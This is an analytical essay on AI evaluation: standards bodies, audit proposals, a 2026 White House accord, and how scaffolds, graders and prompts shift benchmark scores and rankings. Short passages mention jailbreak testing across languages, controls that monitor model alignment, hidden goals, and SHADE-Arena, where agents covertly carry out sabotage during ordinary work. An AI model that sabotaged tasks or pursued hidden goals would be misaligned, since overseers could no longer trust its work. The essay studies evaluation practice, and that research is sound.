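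The standard will not prescribe particular tests. NIST considers the field to be "developing too rapidly" for a specific, technical standard, so it plans a general framework in which each organisation sets its own objectives. This is reasonable for a standard that has to cover both hospital software and GPT-6 Astra, but it does little to make two developers' results comparable.

The testing standard was also still an outline when NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, though a companion standard on public documentation for models and datasets had reached its first full draft. NIST will submit a draft of the testing standard to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. SC 42 would then have to accept the project and reach consensus on the text, and NIST expects no special influence over the result.

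In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, asked for more specific guidance, including an appendix on the most advanced general-purpose models. It pointed out that a program for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays has a narrow, well-understood task, whereas the abilities and risks of a general-purpose model are much harder to specify in advance. It also asked NIST to distinguish between a model and a finished product with safeguards. These are sound requests, but the Forum recommended its own technical reports as a basis for the appendix, which would give developers considerable influence over the rules for testing their own models.

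NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) goes further towards custom tests, offering a four-stage method for designing an assessment around one organisation's needs. This could help a hospital choose software, but two developers who followed it would probably end up with different tests.

### Common tests without a common standard

Although there is no international standard, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to test models on private data with common metrics and scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Researchers contribute datasets from their own fields, and developers submit models. Each developer learns how its model compares with others, and NIST keeps the data out of training. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle images as well as text.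 Participation is voluntary, and the programme seems designed to measure models' performance more than their danger.

DualChem is closer to a safety test. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, built it with the same NIST centre, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the best model and the typical score. The models answered most of the questions they recognised as possibly dangerous.

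NIST has demonstrated a statistical method using results from 22 leading models on three common benchmarks. In many cases, the method estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### What evaluators should publish

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's innovation department (ISED) contributed to the Network's advice, proposes that every evaluation report include at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

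ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may not be better. Comparing intervals is a rough method, however. If both models answered the same questions, an evaluator can look at the ones on which they differed. Suppose they differed on only four, and the second model got all four right. If the models were equally good, a split this one-sided would still occur one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴), so the four-point lead would remain weak evidence.

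ISED also recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could receive more sensitive material, and the developer could see the vulnerabilities it needs to fix.

The Network has not agreed on a common form for reports. According to the UK AI Security Institute, participants in its discussions could not agree on how flexible a template should be. They also left open what information evaluators should share and how to test complete systems as well as models. A fixed template would make it obvious if an evaluator had left out the number of attempts, but ISED warns that a template that is too rigid could encourage gaming. For most comparisons, it would probably be enough to require a short section on attempts, limits, reasoning effort and grading, and let evaluators decide how to report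 the rest.

Researchers are also trying to find out where experts agree. *Evaluation Cards* includes a systematic review of testing practices, and in June 2026 its findings were already being used in a Delphi study on evaluation standards. A Delphi study questions experts in several rounds and shows them a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so they can reconsider their own. The researchers acknowledge that their review relied on highly cited work and may under-represent newer or marginal views. The Delphi study could correct this, but only if its experts come from outside the group of highly cited authors.

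### Who may test, and which results are unsafe

Under AEF-1, evaluators report on their own independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a more formal system in which a standards body would set minimum requirements and separate oversight bodies would approve evaluators and enforce the rules. The requirements would cover test design, approved methods, report templates and the treatment of uncertainty.

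The paper also recommends separating criteria that evaluators can already check from those they cannot yet measure reliably. For example, an approved evaluator could certify a model's score on DualChem, but not that the model has no hidden goals. This would help keep evaluators from certifying more than they can check. The paper also warns that a profitable evaluation industry might reduce its work to quick checklists.

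Brundage and colleagues want a standard process but would let auditors choose their own methods and criteria, so that a company can't limit them to checking tests it picked. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

Letting auditors choose their own methods makes it harder for companies to prepare for a known test, but it also makes results harder to compare, because two auditors may choose different tests. A standard could require a few common tests and let auditors add others.

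Neither the Network nor NIST specifies which scores are unsafe. DualChem can compare models' knowledge of risky chemistry, but there is no agreed score at which a developer must add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators often consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This makes sense for facts found in any textbook, but if each developer compares its model only with rivals' models already on sale, all of them could become more dangerous in small steps that each look acceptable. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline, such as what a person can do with a search engine, would avoid this.

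The main guidance covers these points:

| Document | Status | How to run a test | How to report it | What is unsafe | Who may test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's *Best Practice* | Published, voluntary | Yes, for automated tests | Partly: settings and uncertainty | No | No |
| NIST's AI 800-2 | First draft, January 2026 | Yes, for automated tests | Yes | No | No |
| NIST's testing standard | Outline | General framework only | General advice | Left to each organisation | No |
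| ISED's advice | Published, voluntary | No | Yes | No | Only disclosure of conflicts |
| AEF-1 | Published, voluntary | Conditions such as time | A public checklist | No | Yes |

### Laws on outside evaluation

Voluntary standards would have more effect if a law required outside testing. NPR reported after the White House meeting on AI in September 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluations or specified how extensive they should be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that such laws are necessary because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

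SecureBio's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports his argument. OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before release, but SecureBio got four, even though it had reduced the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' capabilities.

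In the European Union, the AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. The Code of Practice, from which Charnock and colleagues derived their access levels, sets requirements for the quality of tests. According to the Network's guide, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the score does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (the score holds in real use) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain the same score).

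Developers could meet all three criteria with different tests. One might limit a hacking test by time and another by the amount of text, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on ExploitGym. Both tests could be valid and reproducible without showing which model is better at hacking. The Code therefore improves the evidence about each model but does not make results comparable between models.

Shared software could help close this gap. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a set of tests for producing evidence under the Code. The tests use baseline prompts, altered versions of them and scenarios with agents, and the results include an average and a worst-case score. The worst-case score matters because a model that refuses almost every dangerous request may still fail when someone rewords it. To check the AI graders, two people scored 96 items without seeing the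 graders' verdicts. The sample is small, but the check follows the Network's advice.

Countries could share tests like these without adopting the same laws. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* suggests that one government could require an evaluation and another could leave it voluntary, while both use the same test. A developer would then have to prepare only once, which would especially help small companies.

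*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in the United States, the NIST centre signed voluntary agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had frequently supplied versions with fewer safeguards. A single team with this much access is well placed to compare developers, but some testing can take place in classified settings, so the public may never see the comparison.

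*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes three federal proposals from the first days of June 2026: an executive order on AI innovation and security, a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published the next day, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The blueprint and the draft bill have no legal force, and several months later NPR still found no mandate for outside evaluation.

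A mandate would also need enough evaluators to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted legislation for independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. If a law immediately required a long evaluation of every new model, many evaluations might be rushed. Legislators could begin with the most capable models and a few common tests, then extend the requirement as more evaluators qualify.

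### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine:

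1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

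Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight and uses the word "should" for the controls. The signatories still made a public promise, declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*.

The agreement still marked a change in the administration's position. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but he attended the White House lunch where the executives reached the agreement.

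The accord does not require comparable results. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls should achieve. Suppose one company designs a filter to stop 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks and another designs one to stop 90%. If both filters perform as designed, both companies pass, even though the second filter lets through ten times as many requests. Auditors could measure the difference by running the same set of requests through both filters.

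The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. These meetings could produce a common test, but the companies would be writing the rules for their own audits. Evaluators and government scientists would need a say in those rules to prevent the companies from choosing tests they all already pass.

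*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they keep to this timetable, the auditors will start work before the standards are ready, and at first may have little to check each company against except its own rules.

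## How much do results depend on the tools used?

Until common standards exist, anyone comparing AI models has to rely on scores that different organisations produced with different software. This matters only if the software greatly affects the scores. Researchers have studied this by comparing published scores for the same model, and by changing one part of a test while keeping the model fixed.

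### What published scores show

*Evaluation Cards* contains the largest comparison of published scores. In June 2026 it applied its reporting format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, using the Every Eval Ever records.

One collection of published test results covers 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of these had results from only one party. The collection doesn't include every published test, so a second result may exist elsewhere. The software used to match different spellings of the same benchmark's name was also right for only 77.4% of a sample of 200 names. When it mistakes one benchmark for two, it hides a second result, and when it merges two different benchmarks, it can create a false disagreement.

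The researchers then checked whether reports gave enough detail for someone to repeat the test. They counted 50,461 result paths, each being one model's score on a specific part of a benchmark under a specific metric. For ordinary tests, they looked for two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, they also looked for details such as the limits on the run. Of all the paths, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. For 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave neither basic setting, while the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these fields on average.

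A score can be correct even if a setting is missing from its record, and sometimes there is no setting to report. For example, GPT-6 Astra's API rejects the temperature setting. Even with a complete record, others may not be able to reproduce the score, because the check doesn't cover the hardware or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

To measure disagreement, the researchers subtracted the lowest reported score from the highest and flagged any difference above 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a percentage scale. They flagged 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, but only 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations of model and benchmark that several organisations had reported on. The second figure is lower probably because most of those combinations had no metric that the researchers could compare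 across organisations. The 51.9% therefore applies only to a small set of published results.

A flag also does not identify the cause. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The two organisations may have used different prompts or settings, or they may have tested different models, since Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes.

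Some of the flagged differences could be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, its scores on two identical tests would differ by more than 5 points about 60% of the time.

### What government institutes found when they tested together

Government institutes have been able to investigate causes more closely because they shared their methods and results. Their international network has held three joint exercises:

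| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tests | Main things that varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Software and prompts |
| Second | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Jailbreaks and requests involving crime, privacy or intellectual property | Ten languages |
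| Third, fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | Two main models, A and B | Agents given harmful or risky tasks | Nine languages, two AI judges |
| Third, cybersecurity | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two open models, E and F | Two sets of hacking challenges | Prompts, tools, temperature, attempts, token limits |

In the first exercise, the institutes agreed to give Llama eight worked examples before each mathematics question, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports that Llama still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The three teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After the teams corrected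 this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On the reading test, the institutes used different prompts on purpose. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time adapting its instructions to the test and got a score of 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while the UK gave basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. Debugging can't remove this difference, because no team made a mistake. The institutes considered reporting the range of scores across several prompting strategies.

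*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards worked in ten languages. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, by at most about 10 to 15%. The gap varied by subject. Jailbreaks worked especially well in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, results were worse in English than in some other languages.

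An AI judge also graded the answers and disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Both disagreement rates are higher than the 11-point gap between the models, but the judge could still have ranked the models the same way, because the gap would not change if it was equally lenient towards both.

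Human graders can also reach different verdicts for good reasons. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had already expired in Canada.

### Testing agents one setting at a time

The third exercise moved on to agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and model B in about 23%. The better AI judge disagreed with human graders in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. They disagreed partly because some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed these agents for partly complying, but some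 of the AI judges passed them because the agents hadn't finished the task. Partly because of such disagreements, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran a joint evaluation of how agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work.

The cybersecurity part came closer to a controlled experiment. Each institute started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running shell commands and Python code. They then changed one setting at a time. The prompt tests and their baseline used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7.

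The models scored slightly lower with two structured prompts meant to encourage reasoning. On Intercode, a set of 79 hacking challenges, model E's score fell from 67.5% to as low as 62.0%, and model F's fell from 56.5% to as low as 50.8%. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompts, so part of the drop may have been chance.

As the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, model E's score on Intercode fell by about two-fifths, while model F's stayed about the same. Model F's other settings already prevented it from choosing very unlikely words, which may be why its score hardly changed.

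Doubling the token limit made almost no difference on Cybench, a harder set of 40 challenges, even though model E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. This was because the model mostly used the extra tokens to repeat approaches that had already failed.

Removing the shell or Python tool lowered scores somewhat, but models E and F both found workarounds, such as running shell commands from inside Python. On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased model E's token use 13-fold and model F's 120-fold. Most of this effect would not show up in the success rate alone.

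The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One task's instructions said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty environment in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. These figures are rough because an agent's own mistake can produce the same error message, but they suggest that a faulty test may not affect every model equally.

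### Changing the scaffold

Other researchers have focused on the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. The simplest scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. The third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. Starace set the hypotheses in advance and gave each model three attempts at each question.

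On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus figure excludes runs that a software defect interrupted, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. Excluding them could exaggerate the effect if the defect interrupted harder questions more often, so the true gap may lie between the two figures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the others, which may explain part of the gap.

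The most capable models were not generally less sensitive to the scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction. On the harder questions, dividing the work among several roles helped the Claude models but not Google's or OpenAI's. This suggests that some scaffolds suit one developer's models better than another's. However, Starace turned off extended reasoning for every model, so the results may not apply to how people normally use these models.

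*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar experiment on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet when it acted without writing out its reasoning, but came last when it reasoned before acting. These results are weak evidence for the size of the effect, because each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks. The largest change corresponds to four tasks, and the standard error of the difference would be 18 points for a model that solves about half the tasks.

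The public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, provides more data, but its comparisons are less controlled. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares submissions that share a model, a scaffold, or both. The median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points for the same model with different scaffolds, 12.0 points for the same scaffold with different models, and 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks.

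Teams chose what to submit and improved their scaffolds over time, so these ranges reflect several causes. The paper also treats each score as the sum of a scaffold effect and a model effect, which explains 98.9% of the variation. But this fit has 16 free parameters for only 20 scores, so it would look good even if that assumption were wrong.

### Changing the question format and the grader

Scaffolds can have less effect on safety tests than how testers ask and grade the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three scaffolds in 60,112 evaluations of six models. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests. Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the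 model and combined the answers.

Gringras found a likely reason in the software. The tests were multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it divided up a question. The copies therefore answered an open-ended question, and the final step had to turn their replies into one of the original options.

In a separate experiment with the same questions, removing the answer options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias test and by 19.6 points on the sycophancy test, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. The grading changed too, because software read the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge scored the open ones. The result therefore doesn't show that open questions make a model less sycophantic.

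The choice of grader could also change the conclusions. If Gringras had detected refusals with a keyword search instead of an AI judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

### Are the effects larger than the gaps between models?

An effect of 5 points matters little if one model leads by 40, but it can decide the order of two models that are 4 points apart. Three of the sources allow a comparison on the same test:

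| What changed | Test | Effect on a model's score | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Intercode | Up to 6 points | 11 points between models E and F |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench | 15.6 points (median range) | 12.0 points (median range) |
| Map-reduce scaffold | Sycophancy | From −16.8 to +18.8 points | 38 points between the best and worst of six |

Leading models often score closer together than the models in this table. On ExploitGym, for example, Claude Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only about 4 points. The largest scaffold effects on GAIA and SWE-bench are several times that size, although those are different tests.

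The choice of tools can have a large effect on scores without changing how systems rank. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In that study, changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable. This would happen if a better scaffold helped most models by a similar amount.

### Chance, tool effects and poor fit

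The same model can score differently on the same test by chance. In the joint cybersecurity exercise, model F made ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Repeating the test and using more tasks both reduce this uncertainty, though in this exercise most of the benefit of repetition came from the first five attempts.

A tool effect raises or lowers every model's score by a similar amount. For instance, a strict grader might take 10 points off every model's score. Evaluators can still rank the models if they use the same grader for all of them, but they can't safely compare the scores with a fixed safety threshold. They can fix this by checking the grader against human judgements and correcting it. Running more attempts would make the scores more precise but wouldn't remove the grader's error.

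A tool that fits a model poorly puts that model at a disadvantage, even if evaluators use the same tool for every model. Anthropic found this in 2025, when OpenAI's models made errors with Anthropic's text-only tool format. Evaluators need to adapt the tool or try several, including one that suits each model.

To tell whether a tool affects models in general or suits one model poorly, an evaluator needs to run at least two tools on at least two models, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance. In Gringras's sycophancy test, switching from direct questions to a map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Llama 4 therefore gained 35.6 points relative to Opus 4.6. The average change of only 1 point hides this shift.

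Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these sources of variation across 22 agent benchmarks. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, leaving out effects that shift every model equally. In simplified notation, the formula for one benchmark is:

*R* = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *F*/*s* + *E*/(*n* × *s*))

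*M* is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *T* comes from models being better at different tasks, *F* from models suiting different scaffolds, and *E* from everything else, including chance. The test uses *n* tasks and *s* scaffolds. If *M* is 1, *T* is 2, *F* is 0.5 and *E* is 3, reliability is 0.65 with 100 tasks and one scaffold. Using 1,000 tasks raises it only to 0.66, because *F* is divided by the number of scaffolds, which is still one. Running the original 100 tasks in three scaffolds raises it to 0.84 and takes less than a third as many runs as using 1,000 tasks in one scaffold.

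The real data show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1. They also estimated how closely the rankings from two scaffolds would agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so a ranking from a single scaffold may be trustworthy on some benchmarks and nearly useless on others.

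Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Leaderboards are therefore more trustworthy for a customer choosing between two finished coding products than for a regulator comparing the capabilities of the underlying models.

Using a wider range of tests helps answer the regulator's question. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings on varied agent work from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimates for individual benchmarks are less certain, because their main data source, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had only two or three scaffolds for each of its nine benchmarks.

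## Can separate testing under each developer's tools replace common tools?

When each model is tested only with its own developer's tools, nobody learns how it would have scored with another developer's. This doesn't matter for some purposes. If a developer finds that its model helped plan a cyberattack, that is a problem regardless of what another company's tests would have shown. But when two developers publish different failure rates, readers who want to know which model is safer have to work out how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tools.

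### What goes into a score

We can write the score from one test as a sum:

score = model effect + tool effect + fit + chance

The model effect is the part of a score that a model contributes under any tools. The tool effect is what the tasks, scaffold and grader add to or subtract from any model's score. Fit is the part specific to one pairing of model and tools.

Suppose two developers measure how often a model does something unsafe. In this invented example, fit and chance are zero:

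| | A's tools | B's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 8% |
| Model B | 26% | 14% |

B fails 6 points more often than A under either set of tools. But parallel testing produces only two of these figures, 20% for A and 14% for B, so B looks 6 points safer. This happens because A's tools are harsher and add 12 points to any model's failure rate, which is more than A's 6-point advantage.

Running the tests more often would not reduce the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), that effect shrinks only if evaluators vary the choice.

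### Correcting the scores with a reference model

A reference model is one model that every developer runs under its own tools. Suppose it fails 30% of the time under A's tools and 18% under B's. The model is the same, so the 12-point gap comes from the tools. Adding 12 points to the 14% failure rate of B's model gives an estimate of 26% under A's tools. That is worse than the 20% for A's model, so the correction puts the two models in the right order. Neither developer has to show the other its tests.

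Examiners have long used the same idea. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that they put different versions of an exam on one scale using questions or candidates that the versions share. AI models are convenient candidates because they can take every version, which is rarely practical for people.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scores covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, but enough models were tested on several benchmarks to connect them all. The method gives each model a single number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%.

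The curve avoids the impossible results that simple subtraction can give. If a model failed 10% of the time under A's tools, subtracting 12 points would give a failure rate of −2% under B's. Evaluators can use odds instead. The reference model's odds of failing are 0.43 under A's tools and 0.22 under B's, a ratio of about 1.95. Multiplying the odds for B's model by that ratio gives a failure rate of 24% under A's tools, compared with 26% from adding 12 points. The models rank the same either way here, but the ranking of two closely matched models could depend on the method.

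The correction also increases sampling error, because it combines four measured rates instead of two. With 500 independent attempts for each rate, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 3.6 points, compared with about 2.7 if both models ran under A's tools. A 6-point gap would be fairly convincing in the direct comparison but doubtful after the correction.

Developers also have a reason to cheat. If A made the reference model fail 36% of the time under its tools, the apparent tool gap would grow to 18 points and B's corrected rate would rise to 32%. An outside evaluator should therefore run the reference model, or at least check the transcripts.

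### When the tools suit one model badly

Now suppose A's tools suit B badly, so B fails 32% of the time under them, and nothing else changes. The reference model still shows a 12-point gap, and the correction still predicts 26% for B, which is 6 points too low.

The correction at least ranks A and B correctly in this case, because the poor fit puts B further behind. If A's tools had suited B unusually well and B had failed only 17% of the time, B would be safer than A under A's tools and less safe under B's. The correction would still predict 26%. There would also be no single correct ranking, because it would depend on which tools people cared about.

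Results from real models suggest that fit can be large enough to matter. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used the same four-part sum to analyse five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold and fit for 12% each, and chance for 18%. A reference model can remove the scaffold's share but not the equally large share due to fit.

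We can also test the correction on published data. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models as assistants in a simulated bank, with five scaffolds and 156 cases. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when it had the bank's rules in its prompt and a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. When it had no reviewer and had to search for the rules, it handled 82.1% correctly and fell from first place to last. The same change lowered the other three models' scores by 1.9 to 3.2 points. An evaluator who used any of those three as the reference model would have predicted at least 90% for Qwen, which is about 8 or more points too high.

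This is the least favourable pair of scaffolds in the study, and some of the error could be chance. Huyut tested whether the scaffolds affected the models differently, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

A study of commercial models comes closer to the choice between parallel testing and common tools. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, ran three models in OpenClaw, an independent scaffold, and then in their own developers' products, which were Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Claude models. The overall score combines completing the task with respecting limits on tools, files and information, and higher is better:

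| Model | OpenClaw | Developer's own product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.4 came first in the common scaffold and last when each model used its own. The order also reversed on the part of the score that measures only whether models kept to the limits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in its own scaffold, Codex, which gave it more opportunities to break a rule. GPT-5.4 also graded some of the work, but it did so in both set-ups, so bias towards its own work would not easily explain the reversal.

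The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code. A regulator interested in the models themselves can't rely on either column alone, because OpenClaw may suit the Claude models badly. The tasks and grading were the same throughout, but in full parallel testing developers choose those too, so scores could differ even more.

### Choosing a better reference

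The reference model should be about as capable as the models under test. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, so a weak reference model would understate the tool gap. The pattern may be different for ordinary task performance. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models and seven scaffolds, stronger models were less sensitive to the scaffold on one measure of success, but on another measure, sensitivity had little relationship to model strength.

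Research on AI judges supports the same conclusion. To save money, evaluators often compare every model's answers with those of one "anchor" model instead of comparing every pair of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge, and that very strong and very weak models make poor anchors. It recommends against using an anchor to compare three or fewer models. Although this is a different kind of test, the advice also makes sense for OpenAI and Anthropic. With only two models to compare, it is better to run both under the same tools.

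No reference model can correct for tests that measure different things. Ho and colleagues' method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and its prediction errors show where that assumption fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If developers write most of their tests in the areas they specialise in, the correction will be least reliable for those tests.

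A control task can help detect a poor fit between a model and the test software. If a model can't do harmless work in that software, its failure at a harmful task doesn't show that it is safe. In 2025 Anthropic ran SHADE-Arena, in which an agent must do an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well the models could work in Anthropic's software, which did not preserve their hidden reasoning between turns. They could estimate this because they had also scored the ordinary jobs.

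### The case for parallel testing

The best argument for parallel testing is that developers know how to get the best performance from their own models. Wang and colleagues' medical tests show how easily an outsider could go wrong. Some scaffolds save space by hiding tools behind a search function. In 95 of 96 runs of one experiment's calculation tasks, a Qwen model found the tools it needed but called them directly by name, which the scaffold did not allow. In Hermes, a released product, turning off the search function raised the same model's score on 12 browser tasks from 0.17 to 0.50. An engineer who had trained the model would probably have spotted the problem quickly.

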